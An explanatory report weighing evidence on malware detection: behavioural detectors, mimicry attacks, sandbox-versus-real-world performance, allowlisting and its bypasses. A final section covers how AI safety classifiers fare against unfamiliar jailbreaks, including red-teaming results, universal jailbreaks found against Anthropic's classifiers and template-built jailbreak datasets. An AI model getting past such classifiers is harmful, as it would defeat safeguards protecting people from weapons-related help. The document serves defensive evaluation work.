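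To check a new run, the detector counts the pairs that are missing from its record. If the fourth call in the example changes from "mmap" to "open", four pairs are new. A run of L calls with a look-ahead of k contains k × (L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, which is 18 here, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues built sendmail's record from 112 test messages designed to cover its normal uses. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but the record needed only about 1,500 entries. The researchers then ran three attacks on sendmail and one on a printing program. With the longest look-ahead, between 0.3% and 5.3% of the pairs of calls made during an attack were missing from the program's record.

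The experiment doesn't provide a false alarm rate. Normal messages produced no mismatches only because the researchers had added every mismatch to the record while building it. They had not yet tried the detector on a mail server in daily use. They also tested one harmless fault, in which two accounts forward mail to each other forever. Its mismatch rate was 2.3%, higher than the rates for one of the sendmail attacks and one run of another, so no single threshold would have caught every attack on sendmail while ignoring this fault.

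Forrest and colleagues also expected their detector to miss some attacks. For instance, an intruder who logs in with someone else's password may never make a privileged program do anything unusual.

Wagner and Soto's 2002 paper *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* described a more general way past such detectors. A skilled attacker can disguise an intrusion so that the detector records only behaviour it classes as normal. They called this a mimicry attack and demonstrated one on a working detector. Such attacks are possible partly because a detector does not record much of what happens. Forrest and colleagues' detector, for example, records that a program opened a file but not which file, so a harmless run and a damaging one can look identical.

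But mimicry restricts the attacker more than repacking does. A repacked program can do everything it did before, while a mimic has to achieve the attacker's goal using only actions the detector accepts.

### Malware families absent from training

Many newer behavioural detectors learn from examples of malware and harmless programs, so they may do worse on families they were not trained on. Dambra, Han and colleagues measured this in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, using 67,000 malicious programs, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 harmless ones. They ran each program for up to five minutes in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing suspicious files. They then trained classifiers on the files' contents (such as byte sequences and strings), the programs' behaviour, or both.

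The researchers also tested the classifiers on two other collections. One contained 18,000 files from 1,500 families absent from the training data. The other contained 16,500 malicious files that antivirus engines had labelled only with generic names. The table shows the accuracy of each classifier.

| Features | Familiar families | Families absent from training | Malware with only generic names |
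|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 95.7% | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| Behaviour | 92.9% | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| Both | 94.8% | 90.8% | 98.5% |

On unfamiliar families, the classifier that used appearance lost 14 percentage points and the one that used behaviour lost 3. This is good evidence that behaviour carries over better between families. The results in the last column suggest the opposite, perhaps because some of those files belonged to families in the training data that the engines had not named.

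The accuracy for familiar families includes harmless programs, but the other two collections contain only malware, so the experiment doesn't show whether false alarms would also rise on unfamiliar harmless software. The malware in those two collections was fairly easy to recognise, since at least 20 antivirus engines already detected each file.

The results depended on the mix of training examples too. When Dambra and colleagues trained the behavioural classifier on a less even collection, with only a handful of files from most families, it detected 32.8% of the malware with generic names, down from 80.5%. This collection was also much smaller, with 4,821 malicious files, so the imbalance may not explain the whole drop.

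### Testing on later malware

A detector in use has to judge programs that appear after its training, but many researchers test classifiers on programs chosen at random from the same period as the training set. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this inflates the results. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and rebuilt or reused two published classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into a number between 0 and 1 and is high only if both are high.

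Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83 when apps were split randomly into training and test sets. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

Random splits give higher scores because malware comes in families. If a family first appears in 2016, a random split will probably put some of its members in the training data and others in the test data. The classifier then only has to recognise close relatives of files it was trained on. A real detector in 2015 would have had no examples of that family.

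A related mistake is to collect the harmless apps from one period and the malicious ones from another. Android gains new functions over time, so a classifier can score well by learning which apps are newer. Testers can also inflate the score by including too much malware in the test set. Trained on data that was 90% malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.30 on later apps when 10% of them were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. The classifier was the same in both tests, but its precision rose with the share of malware, as in Axelsson's calculation.

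*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, tested Drebin over four years without retraining it. Drebin scored 0.85 when the 259,230 apps were split randomly into training and test sets. When it was trained on apps from 2014, its average score was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. In the last three months it was 0.14. A deep-learning version had seemed more durable in the original two-year test, but over four years it did about as well as Drebin.

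Drebin and MaMaDroid examine an app's code without running it, so these results don't show how fast a behavioural detector's performance would decline. Kan and colleagues found that this kind of change over time was less pronounced for malicious Windows programs and PDF files. But the problem with random splits applies to any detector that learns from examples, whether those examples describe a program's appearance or its behaviour.

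### From the sandbox to real computers

Researchers usually train and test behavioural classifiers in sandboxes, but products run them on customers' computers. Kaya and colleagues compared the two settings using about a million traces from an antivirus vendor's customers in over 100 countries. The vendor recorded these traces between January and July 2018 from programs that its earlier checks could not classify. About 900 of the programs later turned out to be malicious and 25,000 harmless. The researchers also obtained traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes.

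They tested three published types of model. The table shows roughly what the best of them detected at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Source of training traces | Source of test traces | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | 49% |

Much of the drop comes from a difference in the files, because earlier checks leave only the hard cases. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match that on customers' computers, detection fell from 93% to 63%, even though every trace still came from a sandbox.

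Researchers often make their tests easier still by discarding files on which antivirus engines disagree. Such files made up 28% of the customer test. Without them, the classifier trained on customers' computers would have appeared to detect 67% of the malware instead of 49%.

The harmless files were also unusually hard to classify. Microsoft was their most common publisher, and nearly all of its files were updates for its antivirus product, Defender. These updates make sensitive changes to the computer, and the classifier gave them an average suspicion score about two and a half times that of harmless programs in general.

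Programs also behave differently from one computer to another, but traces from the same sandbox are usually very similar because each run starts with the same software and nobody is using the machine. For example, the launcher for the game platform Roblox starts a game when the user clicks. Neither sandbox recorded this, so a model trained on their traces would have no example of the program's most ordinary use.

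The models also learned clues that exist only in a sandbox. In one of the two sandboxes, about 3% of the programs had traces containing a file name connected with Spotify, and all of them were malicious. On customers' computers, none of the programs with that file name in their traces were malicious. The researchers found more than 100 such clues, which, like packing, are proxies for malice. They seem to come from the applications installed in each sandbox.

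Malware that tries to avoid sandboxes often stops as soon as it detects one, leaving a very short trace, so a model trained on sandbox traces also learns to treat short traces as a sign of malware. On customers' computers, however, short traces were no more likely to come from malware than from harmless programs.

Letting the model decline to judge unfamiliar traces helped only a little. At a setting where it declined 15% of traces from its own sandbox, it declined 68% of the malicious traces from customers' computers and 46% of the harmless ones. It still detected only about a quarter of the malware it did judge. Rebalancing the training data, training the models to give the same answer for different traces of the same program, and making other adjustments together raised detection from 17% to 22% for models trained on sandbox traces and from 49% to 52% for models trained on traces from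 customers' computers.

The data are from 2018 and from a single vendor, which presumably has far more than it shared. Detection rose from 35% to 41% and then to 46% as the researchers trained on a quarter, half and all of the customer traces, so a vendor with more traces could probably beat these figures. However, the models judged complete traces, after each program had finished running, and a detector that has to stop ransomware before it encrypts anything has less behaviour to judge.

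A product can still be good if its behaviour monitoring has a 49% detection rate. If earlier checks stop 95% of malware and behaviour monitoring catches 49% of the rest, the product stops about 97.5%. Complete products can also use rules and reputation data when malware runs. Their results at that stage vary widely, from the 93% that AV-Comparatives measured to KAIST CSRC's much lower figures.

### Products in the 2025 MITRE evaluation

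The tests described so far mostly check detectors on one file at a time, but an intruder may use stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools, with little or no malware. MITRE, a US non-profit, tests whether security products detect such attacks. It imitates the methods of known hacking groups step by step and publishes what each product detected.

Eleven companies took part in MITRE's 2025 evaluations, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025). One scenario imitated attacks by the criminal group Scattered Spider and included MITRE's first test of attacks on cloud services. The other imitated attacks by Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group. Several companies advertised perfect scores, including Sophos, which says its product raised useful alerts for every step in both scenarios.

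The false alarms make this less impressive. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet blocked harmless activity in one test. MITRE dropped another test, in which the attacker changed which login systems an organisation trusted, because it was hard to tell the malicious changes from legitimate administration. A better record of behaviour would not solve this problem, because an administrator and an intruder can make exactly the same change, differing only in who they are and why they make it.

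Even without the false alarms, a perfect score would be weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because both groups' methods were already known. Comparing companies is also difficult, because MITRE doesn't rank them and only eleven took part, which was fewer than usual and did not include Microsoft.

### An AI agent that analyses unknown files

In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype AI agent that investigates a program much as a human expert would. A language model selects tools that translate machine code into a more readable form, map how the program's parts connect, and examine its behaviour. The agent logs its evidence and then judges whether the program is malicious. Reading the code this way could reveal a purpose that a sandbox would miss, such as that of fast16, which begins its sabotage only during certain simulations.

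Microsoft tested the agent on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems had failed to classify. The files all dated from after the language model's training, so the model could not have learned about them in advance. The agent flagged 26% of the malicious files and 4% of the harmless ones, and 89% of its alarms were correct. On an easier set of Windows drivers, it flagged 83% of the malicious files and 2% of the harmless ones.

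The precision of 89% depends on the unusually high share of malicious files in the harder test. The three figures for that test imply that more than half of the files were malicious. If only 1 in 100 had been malicious, about 6% of the alarms would have been correct. The agent is therefore better suited to examining files that are already under suspicion than to checking every file on a computer.

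A detection rate of 26% is low, but every other automated method had failed on these files. Language models have improved a lot since August 2025, so a newer version would probably find more.

### Whether behaviour removes the need for past examples

Detectors that watch behaviour depend less on past examples than signature-based detectors do, but they still depend on them. One example of malicious behaviour helps detect more future malware than one example of a malicious file, because a mutation engine can make billions of different-looking copies of a piece of ransomware, but each copy still has to encrypt the victim's files.

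The detector still needs enough examples. The behavioural classifier that Dambra and colleagues built detected 24% of the malware with only generic names when trained on 70 families, and 80% when trained on all 670. For the 1,500 families absent from training, the improvement was much smaller, from 83% to 90%.

Detectors that learn from behaviour also need examples recorded on the kind of computer they will protect. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, training on about 500 malicious programs recorded on customers' computers worked better than training on more than 46,000 recorded in a sandbox. The source of a sample matters less for detectors that examine a file's contents, because the file contains the same bytes on every computer.

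Of the methods in this section with published tests, only the one Forrest and colleagues proposed needs no examples of attacks. It needs a nearly complete record of normal behaviour instead, and legitimate activity missing from that record can cause a false alarm. Building such a record is manageable for a mail server that does the same few things every day, but much harder for a home computer whose owner keeps installing new programs.

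## Evidence on allowing only approved programs to run

Forrest and colleagues' detector compared each program's behaviour with a record of what was normal. Allowlisting applies the same idea to the programs themselves. The computer keeps a list of approved programs and runs nothing else, so it can block a new malicious file before anyone has analysed it. Government guidance also calls this application whitelisting or application control.

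### Making the list and keeping it current

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, describes two ways to draw up a list of approved programs. An organisation can get details of known good software from a vendor and add its own in-house programs. Or it can scan an unused, newly set up computer and approve everything on it. If that computer already has malware, the organisation will approve the malware too. In *Operating system hardening* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible for cyber security, prefers a list based on what the organisation's work requires.

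Most products can first run in an audit mode, which blocks nothing but records every program that people use. Administrators add any legitimate programs they had forgotten to the approved list, then switch to enforcement. Some products can ask the user whether to run an unlisted program instead of blocking it, but this leaves the decision to the person an attacker is trying to fool.

After the initial approvals, updates are the main difficulty. An update replaces an approved file with a different one, which the computer may refuse to run until somebody approves it. Most products therefore let administrators name trusted updaters, such as the tool that installs the company's security patches, and automatically approve whatever those updaters install. Administrators can also trust a publisher, a colleague or a network folder. These shortcuts save work, but an attacker who gains control of a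 trusted source can get malware approved.

Some people also need exceptions. ASD's rules of June 2026 let only local administrator accounts and emergency accounts bypass the list.

### Hash, publisher or location

The list needs some way of identifying each program. ASD accepts three, and the table compares them, drawing mainly on the NIST handbook.

| Identifier | What one entry approves | Main weakness | When the list needs changing |
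|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | One exact file, wherever it is stored | Legitimate updates don't match | At every update |
| Publisher's digital signature | Everything from one publisher, or one of its products | A thief with the publisher's signing key can approve malware | When a publisher is new or changes its key |
| Location | Every program in a folder | Anyone who can write to the folder can add a program | When software moves to a new folder |

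Any change to a file breaks a hash match. This makes hashes a poor way to recognise malware, which attackers can easily alter, but a good way to recognise approved programs, because a tampered copy no longer matches. Someone must keep the list of approved hashes current by adding one for every new version and removing those of old versions with known flaws, which attackers could otherwise still exploit.

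A publisher rule still works after a program is updated, but it also keeps allowing the program's old, flawed versions. ASD wants such rules to specify the product as well as the publisher, so that approving one Microsoft program doesn't approve all of them. These rules also can't cover unsigned programs, which were still common when Sedgewick and colleagues wrote.

Location rules need the least work, but they are safe only if ordinary users can't change the folder. This takes some care on Windows. A basic set of rules from ASD approves scripts in the main Windows folder but excludes eleven of its subfolders, including those for temporary files and printing.

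Sedgewick and colleagues considered the combination of publisher and hash generally the most accurate way to identify programs, but warned that maintaining it could be a significant burden. They rejected using file names alone because an attacker can give malware any name.

### How many programs people use

An allowlist would be unmanageable if people constantly ran unfamiliar programs. The CloudAV system recorded every program that ran in a university's computer laboratories for more than six months, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Oberheide and colleagues report an average of 20,500 program runs a day but only 217 distinct programs, so the average program ran about 94 times a day.

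The full list would have been longer than 217, because people use different programs on different days. The number of new files is a better guide to the daily work. CloudAV encountered a file it had not already analysed in fewer than 0.2% of runs, or at most about 41 times a day. An administrator who spent five minutes on each file would need at most about three and a half hours a day for all the laboratories. Trusted updaters would presumably reduce this a good deal, since many of the files must have been new versions of familiar software.

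University laboratories are an easy case, because the university chooses the software. Industrial control systems can be easier still. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Guidelines for Application Whitelisting in Industrial Control Systems* calls some of their components ideal candidates because they rarely change. Home computers are much harder. Sedgewick and colleagues thought allowlisting generally infeasible there because nobody manages the machines centrally. Li and colleagues also found that most program files exist on only one computer, so a vendor can't put them on a shared list in advance.

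None of the three identifiers works on a software developer's machine. Every time a developer compiles a program, it creates a new file with a new hash. The file has no publisher's signature unless the company signs it, and it sits in a folder the developer must be able to change. If 20 developers each compile 50 times a day, they produce 1,000 new programs, about 25 times as many as the laboratories did. The company could automatically sign each one with its own key, but it might then also sign malware on a developer's machine. It could instead approve the whole working folder, but that would also approve any malware that arrived there. Developers also run scripts and install other people's code all day, so many companies would be tempted to exempt them, even though their machines are valuable targets.

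### What the 85% figure measures

The most quoted evidence for allowlisting comes from ASD, then called the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD). Its *Top 4 mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012) reports that at least 85% of the intrusions DSD responded to in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that four measures would have "mitigated" if organisations had adopted them together. The measures were allowlisting, patching applications, patching operating systems and limiting administrator accounts.

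The claim changed as others repeated it. ASD's *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions* applies the percentage to intrusion techniques instead of intrusions, which is a different measure because one technique can account for hundreds of intrusions. Australia's auditors later wrote that the four measures would prevent 85% of targeted intrusions. The Canadian Cyber Incident Response Centre's *Top 4 Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* changed "at least 85%" to "as much as 85%".

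The original figure is an expert judgement about what would have happened, not a comparison of organisations that had adopted the measures with similar ones that hadn't. DSD didn't separate allowlisting's effect from that of the other three measures, so patching alone might have stopped many of the same intrusions. Its analysts could also only count intrusions that somebody had found. Still, DSD had access to the details of real attacks on government networks and had responded to thousands of them since early 2010. The figure is reasonable evidence that basic precautions could have stopped many targeted attacks of the time.

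The agency claimed less for allowlisting than the 85% suggests. The Cyber Security Operations Centre's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014) ranked it first of 35 measures and signature-based antivirus 30th, but said only that allowlisting could provide a "reasonable barrier" against intrusions of low to moderate sophistication, depending on the product and how an organisation set it up. NIST's handbook also advises that allowlisting can be significantly more effective than antivirus against unknown malware. This is plausible given how allowlisting works, but the handbook gives no measurement to support it.

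### Whether organisations manage to do it

The evidence on adoption is better. Australia required its government agencies to implement the four measures by July 2014. That year, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that none of the seven agencies it checked complied with all four. When it rechecked three of them in 2016, only the Department of Human Services had an effective allowlist.

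Of the two that failed, the immigration department had set up allowlisting on its desktops but let more than 1,400 users bypass it to give them more flexibility. The tax office had let each contractor choose its own method, and some areas had no allowlist at all. Human Services succeeded while running many old systems and paying out $172 billion a year, so size and complexity don't rule out success.

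Later audits also found low compliance. In the ANAO's 2017–18 audit, the Treasury met the requirement, but the National Archives and Geoscience Australia did not. GovTechReview's *Best of 2020* reports that a further review found only 4 of 18 agencies met it.

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) gives higher figures from an annual survey. ASD grades allowlisting from maturity level 0 to 3. In 2022–23, 57% of government bodies reached Level 2 or higher, compared with 36% in 2023–24 and 48% in 2024–25. Stricter rules probably explain most of the drop. In November 2023, ASD began to require an annual review of the list and extra restrictions on Microsoft's own tools at Level 2. The survey also relies on self-reporting. The tax office and the immigration department had each reported complying with three of the four measures, but in the 2016 audit, the auditors found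 that the tax office complied with two and the immigration department with one.

These audits and surveys measure whether agencies had a working allowlist, not whether those that did suffered fewer infections.

### Phones

Phones are the largest trial of allowlisting, though app stores approve far more programs than any company would. With few exceptions, an iPhone runs only apps that Apple has checked and signed. Android owners usually get their apps from Google's store but can install others. In its Android security report for 2018, Google found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only its store and on 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere.

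The store's checks may not account for all of this measured difference. People who install apps from other sources may take more risks in general, and Google has an interest in making its store look safe. Google's scanner also counts only apps it recognises as harmful, so the figures would exclude malware that got past both the store and the scanner.

Approval can also fail for many people at once. In 2015, some app developers, mostly in China, unknowingly used a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, that added malicious code to their apps. Apple then approved the apps for its store. The developers were genuine and the apps did what they were supposed to, so reviewers had little reason for suspicion.

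### The Bit9 breach

Bit9, a US company, sold allowlisting software. In February 2013 it announced that attackers had broken into its network and used one of its digital certificates to sign malware. Bit9's product trusted files that carried the company's own signature, so customers' computers treated the malware as approved. Bit9 knew of three customers that the attackers had reached this way. The break-in had begun in July 2012.

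Bit9 admitted that the attackers had entered a handful of its computers on which it had failed to install its own product. The breach therefore doesn't show that they could have beaten the product there. At the three customers, however, the product was running and let the malware through.

A list based only on hashes would have blocked these files, because nobody had approved them individually. Specifying the product as well as the publisher, as ASD now advises, would probably not have helped, because anyone who controls a signing key can also choose the product name in the file. Stuxnet's stolen certificates had already shown that publisher rules have this weakness whoever the publisher is.

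The attackers broke into a security company to reach its customers. That effort suggests that the allowlist was a real obstacle, though only for attackers who couldn't find an easier way around it.

### Attacks that use approved programs

Attackers often find it easier to use programs that are already on the list. Windows includes tools for administrators, such as PowerShell, which can change settings, copy files and download data. Security staff call an attacker's use of such tools "living off the land". The attacker may never need to install a program that the allowlist would block.

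Scripts and documents cause a related problem. A script is a text file of commands that another program, the interpreter, carries out. If the allowlist checks only the interpreter, any script can run once the interpreter is approved. A Word document can similarly contain macros, small programs that Word runs. Many products can also check scripts and macros, but Sedgewick and colleagues found that some could only allow or block a whole scripting language.

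ASD's current rules extend the list to scripts, installers and software libraries, and stop ordinary users from running PowerShell and several other interpreters. They also require Microsoft's blocklist of legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around an allowlist. At the highest maturity level, ASD adds a second Microsoft blocklist, of drivers with known flaws.

These blocklists bring back part of the problem that allowlisting was supposed to solve. Microsoft can list a tool only after somebody has discovered how to misuse it, so the first attacker to find a new method gets past the blocklist, much as new malware gets past a signature scanner. The defender is still better off than with signatures alone, because an attacker can produce endless altered copies of a malicious file, while a computer has a limited number of approved programs and an administrator can remove those nobody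 needs.

Some attacks don't involve a new file. If an approved program has a flaw, an attacker may be able to inject shellcode and run it in memory. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, most allowlisting products checked files in storage and did not protect programs in memory. An intruder with a stolen password may not need malicious code. The Cyber Security Operations Centre noted that attackers commonly used stolen accounts to move through a network and sometimes took data out through the victim's own remote access system. These gaps help explain why Australia combined allowlisting with patching and limits on administrator accounts, and why ASD still tells organisations to keep their antivirus.

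### Windows' built-in controls in 2026

Organisations no longer need to buy a separate product for basic allowlisting, though an administrator still has to write and maintain the rules. Windows 10 and 11 include AppLocker and its successor, App Control for Business (formerly Windows Defender Application Control). App Control can restrict drivers as well as ordinary programs. It can also use virtualisation, which isolates part of the system from the rest, to stop an attacker with administrator rights from switching it off.

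For people without an administrator, Windows 11 has Smart App Control, which uses a Microsoft service to predict whether a program is likely to be safe. If the prediction is inconclusive, the program runs only if it has a valid signature. Nobody has to maintain a list of approved programs, but the feature relies on Microsoft's predictions and publishers' certificates. ASD doesn't count such reputation checks as application control. When Microsoft introduced the feature in 2022, users couldn't exempt individual programs and could only turn the whole feature off, so it was poorly suited to people who write or use unusual software.

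ASD has also published a successor to Australia's Essential Eight, the eight measures that grew out of the original four. iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* reports that organisations will now report their security area by area. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* says existing users can expect the new guidance to align closely with the controls they already have. Future adoption figures may therefore be hard to compare with the 48% for 2024–25, even if agencies' practice hardly changes.

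### Who bears the cost

An allowlist blocks every program that hasn't been approved, so an attacker's usual disguises don't work. A crypter can turn a known malicious program into a million new ones, but none of them is on the list. Testing altered versions in private doesn't help either, because no amount of alteration will produce an approved file. The attacker has to misuse an approved program or gain control of someone who can approve new ones.

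Allowing only approved programs causes a very large number of wrongful blocks wherever people use unusual software. Li and colleagues found about 80 harmless files for every malicious one among files that existed on a single computer. If a system blocked all such files, about 1.2% of its blocks would be correct, a precision too low for most detectors to be useful. By the rule for automatic blocking, blocking them all is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 80 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

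Allowing only approved programs is easy to justify on a payment terminal or an office computer with a few standard programs. Wrongful blocks are rare there, and each may require only a call to the support desk, while an infection could stop the business. The restriction may not be as easy to justify for a developer who loses an hour's work to wrongful blocks several times a day. Legitimate users face the same problem when AI companies open a model only to people they have approved.

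Organisations can make allowlisting easier to introduce by starting with some users first. The Cyber Security Operations Centre suggested senior executives and their assistants, who are likely targets and usually run only a few programs. It added that an executive who clicks on a malicious attachment and learns that the allowlist blocked it may then support extending allowlisting to everyone else.

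## Tests of AI safety classifiers on unfamiliar attacks

People keep asking AI systems things nobody has asked before, so a company can't list every acceptable request the way it can list the programs its office computers need. AI companies therefore rely on safety classifiers that learn from examples. In tests on kinds of attack missing from those examples, the classifiers have caught anywhere from none to nearly all of the attacks.

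### How companies build a safety classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic began with a policy, called a constitution, that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of each kind.

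To make these examples more varied, the researchers translated and paraphrased them and disguised some with known jailbreaks. They also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new ones. They trained two classifiers on all this material and a large collection of ordinary harmless text. One classifier scores the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each word or part of a word, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

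The researchers set the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attempts in a collection of jailbreaks, subject to limits on false refusals. The table shows where this process uses known attacks.

| Step | Use of attacks already seen |
|---|---|
| Write the policy | None, but it covers only harms the company has thought of |
| Generate harmful and harmless examples | None |
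| Disguise some of the examples | Known jailbreaks and variations on them |
| Train the classifiers | Whatever the examples contain |
| Set the thresholds | A collection of jailbreak attempts |
| Retrain later | Jailbreaks that got through and that somebody noticed |

A classifier can therefore recognise a plainly worded request for a nerve agent even if nobody has made that request before. Past attacks matter more when the attacker disguises the request.

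### Anthropic's first system

Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming it, which means having people attack it to find weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need help with many steps to make a weapon, so one leaked answer is of limited use.

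About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so some of the answers counted as successes were probably of little use. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

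The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to fewer than 5%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, they led to about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

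This is good evidence that a classifier can detect attacks that use disguises it was not trained on. Detection also generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of disguise to the training data. However, all 5,681 attempts concerned the same ten questions, and the researchers made them by combining a much smaller number of techniques, so they amount to far fewer than 5,681 independent tests.

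A fixed set of attempts also can't adapt to the defence the way people can. In Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further red-teaming of the earlier design found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Finding each one took 27 hours on average. The earlier design was vulnerable partly because it judged the request and the answer separately, so the new design judges each answer together with the request that led to it. The impossibility theorem of Glukhov and colleagues doesn't apply to this kind of filter.

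Running a large classifier over everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the final version starts with a probe, a very small classifier that adds almost no compute because it uses internal activity the protected model already produces. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

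| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly costs less to run, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, the fewest attempts made on any system in the table. At the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate of the system in the third row, that chance would be 48%. The final version may well be harder to break than both, but this result is not enough to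 establish it.

Participants in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but the programme also found no fully detailed universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, and experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. This comparison exaggerates the new design's benefit, because their own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

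Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. One attack that worked on the earlier design lowered a Claude model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The researchers expected attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

### Learning from one example of a jailbreak

When someone finds a new jailbreak, the company can retrain its classifier. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a few examples help. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, then retrained an existing classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the results.

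The success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attempts with the same strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions of those strategies. Across both kinds of test, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers retrained on the original examples alone and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

The researchers also had a language model write text patterns that matched the examples, much as an antivirus analyst writes a string signature. These patterns worked well on the same strategies but lost much more of their effectiveness on the altered versions than the retrained classifier did.

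Every altered version was closely related to one of the examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a wholly new strategy. It also assumes that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that responding quickly may not be enough if a single harmful answer can cause great damage.

### Freezing a detector for nine months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to an antivirus retrospective test. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of all the later jailbreaks and 94.5% of those in the last month.

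Retraining every week raised the overall figure to 99.7%. Nobody had to label the new prompts. The detector's own verdicts worked as well as correct labels, apparently because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to keep up. But when the detector started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, at a false alarm rate of 1%, retraining on its own verdicts gave slightly worse results than not retraining.

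The decline was much gentler than that of the Android malware detector Drebin because of how the dataset was built. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts by combining 76 templates from one website with different harmful questions. They drew the templates at random, weighted by popularity, so many of the later prompts could repeat a template from the training month.

Piet and colleagues also tested two automated attacks that were absent from the data. The regularly retrained detector caught 9% of the prompts from one and 12% from the other. Retraining the detector on its own labels is unlikely to fix this, because it would label most of these attacks harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

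They had a second detector for such cases, which tests a suspicious prompt's effect by replacing its harmful question with other harmful questions and checking whether a model answers those too. This detector caught 40% and 59% of the unfamiliar attacks. But on the main collection, it caught 81.5% of jailbreak attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 99.8% for the retrained detector. Part of that difference is harmless, because the second detector doesn't flag jailbreaks that don't work.

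### Leaving out whole datasets

Researchers often train a classifier on part of each public dataset and test it on the rest, so the test items closely resemble the training items, as they do in random splits of malware. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect of this resemblance with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, training each classifier on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out.

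The usual method gave an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With whole datasets left out, the AUC fell to 0.912. In repeat tests with three other underlying language models, it fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on the Safeguard dataset, but from 94.5% to 69.1% on Jayavibhav. On one dataset of attacks on AI agents, the classifier detected 98.9% of attacks when it read the internal activity of a Llama model and 0% when it read that of a small Qwen model. A developer therefore can't predict from an average how a classifier will do on the next unfamiliar dataset.

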